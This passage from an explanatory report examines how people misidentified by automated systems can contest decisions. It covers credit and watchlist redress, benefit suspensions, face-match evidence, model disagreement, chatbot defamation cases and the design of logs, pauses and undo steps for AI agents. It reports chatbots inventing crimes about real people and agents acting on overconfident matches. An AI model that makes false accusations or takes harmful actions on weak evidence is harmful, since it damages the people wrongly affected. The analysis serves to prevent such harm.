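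Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting, argued that Congress had given each person a right to an accurate file and that a violation of that right should be enough to sue in federal court. He also noted that state courts, which have their own rules about who can sue, might still hear such claims.

The majority's rule has some logic, since the 6,332 people had not lost a sale or a loan. But it weakens the incentive to correct a false entry before somebody acts on it, when a correction would do the most good. It also makes a claim depend on the company's own records of who received the alert.

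Colorado tried to extend a similar right to decisions made with AI. Its 2024 law covered decisions about jobs, loans, housing, insurance and essential government services when AI was a substantial factor, even if a person made the final decision. People who were refused would get the reasons, a chance to correct wrong data and an appeal, with human review where technically feasible. Only the state's attorney general could enforce the law. It was due to start in February 2026, but in August 2025 legislators delayed it until 30 June 2026 to allow time to revise it.

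### A number that separates two travellers

Someone who is repeatedly stopped at airports because her name resembles one on a watchlist can apply to the US Department of Homeland Security's Traveler Redress Inquiry Program and send in copies of her identity documents. If officials find that she has been confused with somebody else, they record this and give her a redress number to add to her bookings, which helps the screening system distinguish her from that person.

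This helps a falsely matched person, who has no entry of her own to delete. A shopper who resembles a listed shoplifter gets nothing similar, and even if a retailer offered it, she may be unwilling to provide a second photograph of her face.

The department has said that about 98% of applicants turn out to have no connection with the terrorist watchlist. Many of them were probably delayed for other reasons, such as a random search, rather than because they were mistaken for someone on the list.

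People who really were on the list, rightly or wrongly, had much less help. The government used to refuse to say whether someone was barred from flying. In *Latif v. Holder* (2014), a federal judge in Oregon ruled the redress process unconstitutional because it gave people no meaningful way to contest their listing. Americans who have been refused boarding can now ask whether they are on the No Fly List and may receive an unclassified summary of the reasons.

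Officials can also end a lawsuit over the No Fly List by taking the person off it, much as Australia ended Madeleine Masterton's lawsuit by dropping her debt. The US Supreme Court made this harder in *FBI v. Fikre* (2024). The government had removed Yonas Fikre from the list and declared that it would not put him back based on the information it then had. The court let his case continue because this declaration did not show that the government wouldn't list him again for the same reasons.

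### Why so few people appeal

Few people in Michigan appealed against fraud findings, partly because many never received a notice, but low appeal rates are common even where notices arrive. KFF, an American health policy research group, found that people with insurance from HealthCare.gov, the federal marketplace, appealed fewer than 1% of the claims insurers denied in 2023. Insurers reversed 44% of the denials that people appealed.

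People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so it doesn't follow that 44% of all the denials were wrong. Still, the comparison suggests that many worthwhile appeals are never filed. One reason is that many people don't know they can appeal. In a 2023 KFF survey, only about 40% of insured adults believed they could appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert.

The best evidence on disputes about records is a 2013 FTC study in which 1,001 people reviewed their credit reports with a researcher's help. About a quarter found an error that might affect their credit score, and four in five of those who filed a dispute got some change to a report. Many would probably have missed the error without the researcher.

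Two years later the FTC followed up with 121 participants whose disputes the credit bureaus had not fully resolved in their favour. Nearly 70% still believed at least one item was wrong, and half of those planned to give up. These people had already found the error, learned how to dispute it and tried once. Telling them about their rights would not be enough to keep them going, but offering a reviewer who had not handled the first dispute might be.

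### Three cases put to the test

For each of the three settings, the table shows how human involvement affects the European and British rights on automated decisions.

| Case | If a person really decides | If a person only approves the result | Rights that remain either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrest after a face match | No right to contest an automated decision | Special police rules may apply | Criminal defence, then a claim for damages |
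| Shop alert | No right to contest an automated decision | Article 22 or Britain's new rules may apply | Access to data, correction, complaint to a regulator |
| Benefit suspension | No right to contest an automated decision | Article 22 or Britain's new rules may apply | Reconsideration, and an appeal once there is a final decision |

**Police.** The GDPR does not cover criminal investigations. A separate EU directive restricts solely automated decisions by the police. Britain has similar rules, but forces can withhold some safeguards, for instance to protect an inquiry, if a person reconsiders the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. Neither set of rules helps much after an arrest, because an officer decides to make the arrest, often with a warrant approved by a judge. Article 86 could be more useful from December 2027, when suspects in the EU could ask what part the software played,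 unless national law makes an exception. American defendants depend on criminal disclosure rules and, after their release, on civil rights suits.

**Shops.** To use the right to contest an automated decision, a customer would first have to show that being sent out of a supermarket affects her as seriously as a legal decision would. That is easier if the system flags her in many stores. She would then have to show that guards act on nearly every alert without really checking it. The right also addresses only some of the errors. A shop had falsely reported Byron Long, who needed the right to correct his data. Staff had confused Monia Indge with somebody else, and she needed an answer to her complaint. In the United States, the Fair Credit Reporting Act doesn't cover a shop's own list of people it suspects.

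The families whose child benefit HMRC suspended would have had the strongest argument that human involvement was nominal, because the temporary staff who stopped the payments had little to go on except the travel data. A court might still accept that staff had made the decisions, since HMRC could name an official in each case.

In Britain, the ordinary right of appeal generally doesn't cover suspended benefits. A claimant can ask for a reconsideration of a final decision and then go to an independent tribunal, but if her payments are suspended, she generally has to complain or wait for a decision without the money. American law is stronger. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that a state must offer welfare recipients a hearing before it ends their benefits. A state can't avoid that duty by having an official approve the computer's result.

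## What evidence does a person need to show that a system is wrong?

A misidentified person who gets a hearing still needs evidence, and an explanation of the decision may not provide it. Suppose an agency tells a woman that it suspects her of fraud because her risk score was 0.73, above its limit of 0.60. She now knows the reason, but she can't tell whether the agency had her income right, how it scored people like her, or whether correcting a mistake would bring her under the limit.

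### Getting evidence before a lawsuit

In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) argues that laws and researchers have concentrated on explaining decisions when people need the means to test them. A court can order an organisation to hand over its records, but usually only after somebody has sued, which takes money and often years. Stewart wants people to get access to the records straight after the decision, in time for an ordinary appeal or complaint. They could then check the data, compare their treatment with that of similar people and try out corrections.

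Stewart supports this with 168 disputes over algorithms between 2012 and 2025, of which 120 had ended. Challengers who got at least some evidence about the system won 101 of 109 cases, counting settlements of $50,000 or more as wins. Those who got none won one of 11. How well the organisation explained its decision made almost no difference. Among challengers with evidence, 92% to 94% won whether the explanation was detailed, vague or absent. All four challengers who had a detailed explanation but no evidence lost.

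These figures don't show how far evidence would improve another person's chances. Stewart acknowledges that lawyers turn down cases they can't prove, and that judges may grant access more readily when a case looks strong. Sometimes a case lacked evidence because it had already failed. Three suits against Uber and Lyft failed because of arbitration agreements before any court examined the software. One person did all the coding, and it is inconsistent. The appendix lists 14 finished cases without evidence, not 11, and records no access in three cases that the main text describes as losses despite access.

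Evidence doesn't help if the law gives the person no claim. Six suits against online platforms failed even though the challengers had full access, mainly because US law shields platforms from liability for what users post. Porcha Woodruff also lost her suit, although the match was false, because the victim had picked her from a lineup, which gave the detective probable cause.

### Four kinds of access

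Freiesleben and colleagues look for evidence that should persuade an organisation to reverse a decision by its own standards. An agency that wants to pursue only cheats, for example, should drop a case against someone who didn't cheat. They propose that the organisation give the affected person four things:

- It tells her whether other models, built in the same way and just as accurate, reach a different result about her.
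- It shows her the information it used. A lender may, for instance, have taken a court record from somebody with the same name.
- It lets her run the model a limited number of times with different information, to see whether a correction would change the result.
- It accepts evidence that the model never considered. A student accused of cheating could show her earlier drafts.

They read the GDPR's right to contest as already covering such access, though the law doesn't spell it out.

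A wrong entry matters only if correcting it changes the decision, which a person can test by querying the system with the correct entry. In the Robodebt example, replacing the averaged income with the woman's real income for each fortnight would have cut her debt from A$4,680 to nothing. A wrong rule is harder to expose with queries than a wrong input. If she could have entered only a yearly total, the system would have averaged it and returned the same false debt every time.

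An alibi is evidence that the model never used. Jalil Richardson was at work 400 miles away when the car was stolen, so he didn't have to deny that he looked like the thief. The software has no place to enter a work schedule, so a person has to weigh it. Freiesleben and colleagues expect the result to be a negotiation.

### When two equally accurate models disagree

Models that perform equally well overall can give opposite results for the same person, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. This happens partly because developers make arbitrary choices, such as which random numbers to start training with.

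Suppose an agency tests two simple fraud models on 1,000 past claims, 100 of them fraudulent. Model A flags anyone who reported income late at least three times, and Model B flags anyone who changed address at least three times.

| Late reports | Changes of address | Honest claims | Fraudulent claims | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 3 or more | 10 | 50 | Flags | Flags |
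| 3 or more | Fewer than 3 | 20 | 20 | Flags | Clears |
| Fewer than 3 | 3 or more | 20 | 20 | Clears | Flags |
| Fewer than 3 | Fewer than 3 | 850 | 10 | Clears | Clears |

Each model classifies 940 of 1,000 claims correctly, wrongly flags 30 honest people and misses 30 fraudsters. Model A flags a woman with four late reports and one change of address, while Model B clears her. Half of the 40 past claimants like her were honest, so each model is 94% accurate overall but right only half the time for people like her. An explanation that the agency flagged her for reporting late would be true, but it would not reveal this lower accuracy.

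Freiesleben and colleagues use such disagreement to calculate a minimum chance of error. If seven of ten equally good models flag her and three clear her, at least three give an answer the data don't justify, whichever answer is correct. If the agency in effect picked one of the ten at random, it had at least a 30% chance of picking a wrong one. The calculation assumes that her data are accurate, and ten models give only a rough estimate. Agreement between models is weaker evidence, because ten models trained on the same faulty wage records could all flag an honest person.

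It isn't clear how often this problem affects real decisions. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) cites research that found that models disagree most on borderline cases and that this disproportionately affects minority groups. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) concludes from predictions of reoffending that the problem may be far less severe than worst-case analysis suggests, because the models' predictions overlap. Developers can combine several models and have the system withhold a result when the models disagree. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) found that this reduced arbitrary predictions in medicine. A benefit agency could send the withheld cases to staff.

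### "You would have been cleared if ..."

A counterfactual explanation describes a change in a person's information that would have changed the result, such as a higher income. Organisations can produce one easily without revealing how the model works. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) examines when such an explanation gives someone grounds to demand that a decision be revoked.

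A counterfactual explanation, which shows how a decision would change if a fact about the person were different, works best against discrimination. If an applicant would have got an interview had she been white, with everything else unchanged, that may be enough to demand a review. Such an explanation can also show that a generally sound pattern doesn't fit one person. In one example, a model predicts that a man is at high risk of chronic fatigue because he is vegan, and vegan diets often lack iron. This reasoning doesn't apply to him because he has thalassemia, a blood condition that tends to leave him with too much iron, but he would need some medical knowledge to see that.

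Counterfactuals are a poor way to find wrong data. Huang and Grote imagine that a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its record of her debts is out of date. If the bank tells her that it would have approved the mortgage with a lower debt-to-income ratio, she can see the mistake, because her real ratio is already low enough. But many other changes would also have reversed the decision, and the bank may mention one of those instead. Showing Aisha her record would be simpler. Counterfactuals are almost useless for contesting a face match, because knowing that a different nose would have prevented the match doesn't help an innocent person show that it was wrong.

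Even an absurd counterfactual may not prove that a decision was wrong. A model that Freiesleben and colleagues trained on German credit records refused someone a loan of 1,344 but would have approved one of 1,382. Asking for more money shouldn't make anyone more creditworthy, so the model probably made a mistake, but the mistake could be the approval. The model also performed poorly overall, judging about 68% of applicants correctly when approving everyone would have been correct for about 70%.

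An organisation that chooses the counterfactual can pick one that hides the problem. Huang and Grote would therefore let people choose several queries themselves, with help from a case worker who knows what to look for. They require only enough evidence to trigger a review, not proof that the decision was wrong. They also assume that software alone made the decision. If an officer or a benefits official made it, the person would also need to know how that officer or official used the software's result.

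### Challenging the system as well as the decision

Huang and Grote deliberately limit contestability to one decision about one person, while the design researcher Kars Alfrink and colleagues apply it to a system's whole life cycle. *Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, 2022) lists five features: built-in safeguards, interactive controls, explanations, requests for human intervention, and tools for scrutiny. In this framework, the safeguards restrict staff as well as software, and some begin while an organisation is still making the business case. Outside groups can request intervention on behalf of the people affected.

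The narrow approach makes it easier to specify what an organisation must give each person. But in Robodebt, proving one recipient's income would not have removed anyone else's averaged debt. Under the broader approach, outsiders could have challenged averaging before the government sent the first letter. Government lawyers raised the problem in 2014, but the scheme went ahead anyway, so an early safeguard also needs someone with the power to stop the project. *Contestable Camera Cars* (2023) notes that nobody had yet validated the framework, and that it lacked guidance and examples practitioners could readily use.

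### Records that can test a face match

A person can test a face match without seeing the software's code if police have kept these records:

| Record | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Original image | Whether the face was clear enough to search, and where the picture came from |
| Every edited copy | Whether an analyst changed the face, and whether only one version produced the match |
| Full candidate list from each search | How high the person ranked, and who else police could have investigated |
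| Similarity scores and their scale | Whether she stood out from the other candidates |
| Threshold | Whether the software reported a match or just ranked the nearest faces, and whether anyone lowered the setting after an empty search |
| Software version and gallery | Which test results apply, and whether a newer version gives the same answer |
| Reviewer's notes | What the reviewer already knew, and which differences they noticed or dismissed |

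In *State v. Arteaga*, the defence asked which edited copy of the picture had produced the list that included the defendant (request quoted in LexBlog's *eDiscovery Implications of Facial Recognition Technology*, 2024). An analyst who keeps editing a picture until a plausible candidate appears has run several searches, each with its own chance of a false match.

The records in Robert Williams's case contained several reasons for doubt. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) reports that the analyst chose the ninth of 243 candidates, and cites an experiment in which longer lists led examiners to make more false identifications. *Peepers & Pixels* (2025) reports that the chosen picture came from Williams's expired driving licence. His current licence photograph was also in the gallery, but the algorithm didn't list it. A second algorithm listed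 neither picture. It was about seven years older than the first and not as good, but its result should still have made the analyst more cautious.

New Jersey is prosecuting Tybear Miles for murder, and he has received the results of two searches. One ranked him eighth out of ten, and the other put five pictures of him in the top five places (Fasciale, 2026, *State v. Tybear Miles*). The state police had no record of a search in his case. The image that police searched came from an Instagram account, which an informant had linked to a man in footage recorded near the shooting. Even a correct match would therefore connect Miles only to the account. The match may well be correct, since his sister and former girlfriend also recognised him in other footage from the area, but no witness identified him as the gunman.

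These records can weaken a match but rarely prove it false, because a lookalike can also get a high score from a clear image.

Public defenders interviewed for *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt* (2024) often felt that when they were about to gain access to important information about software, prosecutors or the vendor withdrew the evidence, or prosecutors offered a better plea deal. This may help the defendant, but nobody then finds out whether the software was wrong.

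### Gaming, trade secrets, privacy and cost

Fraudsters could query a system to learn how to avoid being flagged. Stewart would allow 50 queries per decision, which should be too few to map a model with many inputs. For fraud detection, Stewart accepts that licensed representatives should do the testing, so a claimant accused of fraud would not query the model herself. For criminal investigations, Stewart proposes testing by an inspector general. Organisations can also cheat by giving harmless answers during tests, so regulators would need to run unannounced checks. The risk that suspects will learn to evade detection is a weak reason to withhold the records of a finished face search, because a suspect can't change a picture that police have already searched.

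Companies also want to protect their code. NJSACOP (2025), New Jersey's association of police chiefs, objected in Miles's case to disclosing the source code of software that it said had played "only a minimal role". In June 2026 the state's supreme court declined to order the code's release for now, but required prosecutors to disclose which tools police used and how. Biometric Update's *NJ Supreme Court upholds police FRT disclosure requirement* lists the software, the gallery, all versions of the image and the candidates as the key items. The court's distinction is sensible because most defendants would learn more from the candidate list than from the code.

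A candidate list shows the faces of other people, nearly all of them innocent. A court can limit access to the defence team, and the scores are useful even without names. But a lawyer needs to know who another candidate is to investigate them. Someone who runs enough queries may also be able to reconstruct the model or infer sensitive information. Huang and Grote note that limiting the number of queries reduces this risk but also makes the evidence harder to find.

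Cost is a stronger objection to some kinds of access than to others. Training several models to compare their results is expensive, and so is employing case workers. Stewart expects few people to use the right, because Americans file about 8 million credit report disputes a year, or one for every 25 consumers with active credit. Each dispute costs an estimated $5 to $10, but testing a fraud model could easily cost more than checking a credit entry. Keeping the records of a face search should cost little, since the software has already produced most of them. Stewart would also give organisations a reason to keep the version of a model that made a decision, because the presumption would favour the person challenging them if they discarded it.

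## How can correction be built into AI systems that act on their own?

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as searching records, stopping a payment and writing to the person affected. In most of the cases so far, software produced a match or a score and a person decided what to do about it, but an agent can do both. Human reviewers often miss errors, but removing them also removes the delay in which somebody might notice one.

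Police arrested Robert Dillon eight months after the false match, which left plenty of time for checks that nobody made. An AI agent could suspend a payment within seconds of a false match. It could also save the match in its notes, pass it to another organisation's system and use it again in a later decision. Correcting the original record would leave those copies in place.

The affected person may also find that no official made the decision. Alain Vizcay Osorio could sue the detective who allegedly relied on a face match alone, but someone harmed by an AI agent may face one company that built the model, another that configured it and an agency that deployed it. Abiri (2026) warns in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* that decisions by algorithm become "governance by no one" when they lack reasons, an identifiable author and a real chance of reconsideration.

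### Chatbots that accuse the wrong person

An accusation that a chatbot makes up can be hard to get withdrawn. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who had never been accused of a crime, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill the third and received a 21-year sentence. The answer also correctly gave his home town and number of sons, according to the complaint that noyb (2025), an Austrian privacy group, filed for him with Norway's data protection authority. Holmen had first complained to OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and received a template reply.

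The Decoder, a technology news site, could not reproduce the story with ChatGPT or four other chatbots. It said Holmen's earlier prompts might have influenced the answer, though noyb said ChatGPT's memory function was off. The Decoder reported that OpenAI said it was still reviewing the case.

The error about Holmen was a status error, since the answer was about the right man. Other chatbot errors mix up two people. Google's AI Overview, the summary that often appears above search results, listed the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac as a convicted sex offender. According to Seek Your Sounds, he said the claims came from articles about another man with the same surname. Ridder (2026), in *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit*, reports that MacIsaac learned of the summary when a First Nation confronted him with it and cancelled his concert. The First Nation later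 apologised publicly. MacIsaac sued Google for $1.5 million in February 2026 and dropped the case in July without giving a reason.

American courts have concentrated on what readers believed and what the company knew. The radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI after ChatGPT told a journalist that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled against him in May 2025, and *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, gives the court's reasons. The journalist had seen warnings about errors and realised within 90 minutes that the claim was false. Walters had not shown that OpenAI was careless, and he admitted that he had suffered no damage. According to the post, nobody can win a case of this kind if such warnings are always enough to defeat a claim.

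A company that has received a complaint may find it harder to rely on a general warning. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, alleges that Google's AI tools falsely described him as a rapist, a stalker and a participant in the attack on the US Capitol. He wrote to Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025, and is suing over 22 statements made afterwards. The Delaware judge, Adams (2026), refused to dismiss *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* that July. As a public figure, Starbuck must prove that people at Google knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were. The judge held that his letters might help to show this, and that the Georgia ruling didn't settle the matter because that ruling came after both sides had gathered evidence.

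Nobody outside the two parties knows which false claims Starbuck's letters identified. This matters because a chatbot can produce a different false claim each time, so a company that knows about one may not know about the next. It does know, however, that its product produces false claims about this person.

James Keene, a former FBI operative, faces the same difficulty. His latest complaint alleges that Google privately apologised after its AI Overviews described him in 2025 as serving a life sentence for murdering three women. It also alleges, according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), that another overview mentioned a life sentence in June 2026 and that one in September called him a former drug "kingpin". A judge has let part of his case proceed. As of October, Google had not answered the new complaint.

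Neither Starbuck nor Keene has won damages. Starbuck also sued Meta over its chatbot but later dropped the case, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, may find it easier to prove a loss. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm, reports that customers cancelled contracts after an AI Overview falsely stated that the state's attorney general had sued the company. Wolf River is seeking more than $100 million.

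A Munich court gave the clearest answer about who is responsible. Google's overviews had linked two publishers to subscription scams, apparently by mixing them up with other companies. In May 2026 the court issued a preliminary injunction and held that the overviews were Google's own statements, because Google alone controls the software that writes them. Some of the claims appeared in none of the pages the overviews cited, PPC Land reports, so the publishers would have had nobody to sue over those claims if Google weren't responsible. The ruling can be appealed.

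### Why a false claim is hard to delete

A language model has no separate entry for Holmen that its developer could delete, the way an agency can delete a wrong address from a database. The model generates text from billions of numbers, called weights, which developers adjust during training so that it predicts the next word well. Each weight affects many different answers. The story about Holmen may never have appeared in any document, so there may be no false source to remove.

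Developers have several partial solutions:

| Method | What it changes | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Output filter | Blocks certain names or phrases before the user sees them | The model still produces the claim, and the filter may block true statements or people with the same name |
| Search grounding | Gives the model web pages on which to base its answer | The model may merge two people or add something the pages don't contain |
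| Fine-tuning or "unlearning" | Adjusts the weights to make the claim less likely | The claim may return, and unrelated answers may get worse |
| Retraining | Builds a new model without selected documents | It is very expensive, and doesn't prevent a story that no document contained |

In an earlier noyb case about a wrong date of birth, OpenAI said it could not correct the data but could block certain prompts, according to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*. Such blocks are crude because they can also suppress accurate information. In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT broke off whenever an answer was about to include the name Brian Hood. ChatGPT had falsely said that Hood, an Australian politician, went to prison for bribery. The filter stopped that claim, but it also prevented ChatGPT from telling users that he had helped to expose the bribery.

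Search grounding seems to have worked better for Holmen. After OpenAI added web search, ChatGPT no longer described him as a murderer, though noyb maintains that the false information is still in the system (Dawn (2025)). But MacIsaac and the Munich publishers were harmed by summaries that already used web pages. Grounding makes a model less dependent on what it learned in training, but the model then has to work out which pages are about the same person. Benefit agencies face the same problem when they link records, but web pages usually don't include a birth date to help with matching.

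Unlearning does not reliably remove material from a model. In 2024, Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues tested methods that aim to make a model forget selected material without harming its other abilities. On average, the models kept about 21% of that material. After the researchers compressed the models to use less memory, a common step before release, they could recover 83% of it.

Checking a correction is difficult too, because the same question can get different answers. If a false claim appears in 1% of answers, there is a 37% chance that asking the question 100 times will miss it. It takes about 300 answers in a row without the claim to be 95% sure that the rate is below 1%, and that covers only one wording of the question.

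Holmen's complaint asks for deletion, fine-tuning, and temporary limits on the use of his data during the investigation. For AI agents, the temporary limits may be the most useful of these, because an agency can already stop an agent from acting on a disputed claim, even if nobody knows how to remove the claim from the model.

### Notice and a pause before serious steps

Researchers and companies have already built logs and undo functions for AI agents. The case for the other mechanisms below rests mostly on analogies with human offices and older software.

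People need to hear about an error before it harms them. MacIsaac found out when a concert was cancelled, and Michigan's unemployment agency sent fraud questionnaires to online accounts that people no longer used. An agent could send a notice each time it acts against someone, as Rite Aid would have to do if it resumed face scanning. Abiri proposes short letters in plain language that give reasons for decisions with serious consequences. To help expose a misidentification, the letter should identify the record that the agent linked to the person, who may see at once that it isn't hers. An employer's name is often enough for her to tell, and it reveals little about the person the record really describes.

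An agent that has merged two people's records may send a notice to the wrong person, so it should use the contact details that the affected person gave before the merge. A notice can also tip off a real fraudster. That risk may justify delaying the notice during a criminal inquiry, but it hardly justifies a delay once a payment has stopped, because the claimant will see that the money is missing anyway.

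The strongest evidence for a pause comes from British child benefit, where a payroll check cleared thousands of families after HMRC had already suspended their payments. An agent could make such a check before it acts. Whether it should wait depends on three quantities: the probability r that the match is right, the loss W from waiting if it is right, and the harm H from acting if it is wrong. Acting at once makes sense only if

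r × W > (1 − r) × H

Suppose waiting two weeks would cost an agency €450 in benefits paid to someone who isn't entitled to them, while a wrongful suspension would do €1,500 of harm through missed rent and bank charges. The agent should suspend the benefits at once only if r, the probability that the match is correct, is above 77%. If the harm would be very large or permanent, as when a family loses its home, almost no match is certain enough to justify acting at once. An alert about a gun is different because someone could die during the wait.

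The formula's weak point is that r usually comes from the system that made the match. An overconfident system will often act without waiting. For serious steps, a safer rule requires evidence from a separate source, however high the score. This adds delay and expense to every case, including those where the match is correct.

### Logs and reversible actions

An unnamed member of an email list ran the face search that implicated Kimberlee Williams. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan (2025) argues that agents need shared systems outside the model, partly to link each action to a particular agent, user or organisation. Without that link, a misidentified person may be able to prove the error but not know who has to correct it.

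A useful log would record:

- the records the agent used, and which version of each
- the version of the model, and the rule or permission under which it acted
- each action, including messages to other organisations
- the organisation answerable to the affected person

The last item must be decided before anything goes wrong, because a supplier may disclaim responsibility, as Rite Aid's first supplier did. A simple solution is to make the organisation that uses an agent answerable to the person affected, and let it recover the cost from its suppliers.

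An agent's own account of what it did is a poor substitute for a log. Starbuck alleges that Google's AI generated statements that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users and had a deliberate political bias. Google replies that he can't call the system a habitual source of falsehoods and also rely on its statements about itself. Judge Adams let the allegations stand for now because the case is at an early stage. Google's server records, if they still exist, would be far better evidence of which users received which statements.

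The EU's AI Act will require organisations to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months. That may be too short, since Michigan's software accused people over claims up to six years old. Keeping logs longer also creates a risk, because they become another collection of accusations that someone could steal or misuse.

Undoing an action is easier if the designers plan for it. In 1987 the computer scientists Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed dividing a long database operation into steps and giving each a second operation that compensates for it. If step four fails, the software runs the compensating operations for steps three, two and one. Shishir Patil and colleagues applied a similar idea to language models in 2024 with GoEX, a prototype that lets people check a model's action afterwards and undo it if necessary. GoEX also limits the possible damage from irreversible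 actions, for instance by restricting what the model may access.

An agency can apply the same principle by choosing the mildest action that works. It can hold a payment without closing the claim, or mark a debt as disputed before sending it to a collector. But correcting a database entry doesn't repair the harm it has already caused. No compensating operation would have brought back the home and the dog that Angela Lipps lost while she was in jail.

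### Appeals, copies and repeated errors

An appeal is little use if the reviewer relies on the same faulty data, as staff did when they worked from Michigan's averaged wages. Suppose an agent wrongly suspends 100 people's payments. If a reviewer with a separate source of information catches 80% of the errors, 20 people are still left without their money. A second model that reads the same merged file as the agent may catch none. A different model can help when the first one reasoned badly, but the reviewer needs another source of information to find errors in the record itself.

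People also have to be able to reach the reviewer. The Munich publishers emailed a formal complaint to Google on 2 February 2026. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints at that address and directed them to an online form (LG München I, 2026). They used the form, and Google asked for more information on 24 February. By then, the publishers said, a similar overview had appeared again. A staffed appeal service would cost more than a form, and some people would use it to delay paying what they owe.

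Once a reviewer accepts the error, everyone who received the false claim needs to know. Under the GDPR, an organisation that corrects or erases personal data must tell each recipient, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. An agent with a good log could send these messages within seconds. Each recipient should confirm that it has acted on the correction, because sending a message doesn't ensure that anyone acts on it, as the cancelled gun alert in Baltimore County showed. When the recipients are members of the public, a company may not know who they are, and a public correction can repeat the accusation. Google's later overviews stated, correctly, that the Munich publisher was not to be confused with a dubious company, but this still put the publisher's name next to a scam.

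Individual corrections also have to change how the system acts, as the ignored tribunal rulings against Robodebt showed. An agent could automatically stop taking a type of action when reviewers reverse it too often. Suppose reviewers normally reverse 5% of challenged suspensions. In a batch of 50 challenges, eight or more reversals would happen by chance only about once in 300 batches, so that many would justify stopping to investigate.

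Such a rule depends on people challenging their suspensions, and few people in Michigan appealed. An agency should also check a random sample of uncontested cases. The rule counts only successful appeals, so fraudsters could not shut the system down just by filing many appeals.

Other organisations that use the same model also need to know about the fault. The AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, including breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. Like the Act's right to an explanation, this duty has no practical effect until December 2027. Even then, providers can report only the errors they hear about, and people outside the affected family may not consider one missed payment a serious incident.

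### A payment stopped by mistake

In an invented example, Sara Ali receives €900 a month in benefits, and an employer reports wages for another woman called Sara Ali, who has a different address. Both are refugees whose birth dates officials didn't know, so their files give 1 January 1990. For common names, the earlier record linkage calculation gave a probability of about 51% that such a match is right, without adjusting for the placeholder birth date. Software that gives every name the same weight calculates 98%.

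With the costs above, the overconfident score reverses the decision. At 98%, the expected loss from waiting is €441 and the expected harm from acting is €30, so the agent suspends the payment. At 51%, the figures are about €230 and €735, and it should have waited. The case then runs as follows:

1. On Monday the agent stops Friday's payment, calculates a debt of €2,700 for the past three months and sends a fraud warning to the city's housing office. It logs all three actions under one case number.
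2. The same day it writes to the address and phone number on Ali's original claim, naming the employer and the wages.
3. On Tuesday she replies that she has never worked there. Her reply restores the payment and blocks collection of the debt until a person has reviewed the case.
4. On Wednesday a caseworker from another unit contacts the employer. Asking whether a Sara Ali born on 1 January 1990 works there would only get the answer yes. The caseworker asks for the employee's tax number, which is not Ali's.
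5. The caseworker breaks the link. Software goes back through the log, cancels the debt, deletes the link from the agent's notes and tells the housing office, which confirms that it has removed the warning.
6. On Friday the payment arrives on time. If it had been late, the agency would also have owed Ali any bank charges.
7. The agency searches the log for other suspensions based on a common name and a birth date of 1 January. It restores those payments while staff check them.

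A rule requiring independent evidence would have prevented the suspension on Monday, since the agent could have asked for the tax number itself. The technology in the later steps is fairly ordinary. Steps 3 and 7 are harder for an agency to accept, because it has to pay people before it knows whether they are entitled to the money, and some of them won't be.

### How automation could speed up correction

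Speed makes agents dangerous, but it could also help people who have been misidentified. Michigan did not finish reviewing its old fraud findings until two years after it switched off automatic decisions. If the software had recorded which findings relied on averaged wages, a search could have listed them all in minutes. The agency could then have stopped collecting those debts while staff decided what each person owed.

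An agent could also look for errors without waiting for a complaint. It could compare suspended claims with new payroll data every night, or detect that one watchlist picture keeps producing alerts in shops thousands of miles from where staff took it. These checks wouldn't depend on the affected person knowing her rights, keeping her payslips or finding a lawyer. The closest example is HMRC's payroll check, which staff ran without families having to send in anything.

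Automatic reversals would sometimes be wrong too. An agent that restored every suspended child benefit claim would also have paid the claimants whom HMRC later found ineligible. But an agency can usually afford an extra month's payment to one person more easily than a family can manage without the money, which is a reason to let an agent restore a payment on weaker evidence than it needs to stop one. This argument doesn't apply to a watchlist entry for violence, because wrongly deleting one could put shop staff in danger.

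Whether agents correct errors will also depend on what their operators ask them to do. If an agency judges an agent only by the money it recovers, the agent will look for overpayments. To find people who wrongly lost money, the agency has to assign that search as a separate task and count the payments restored.
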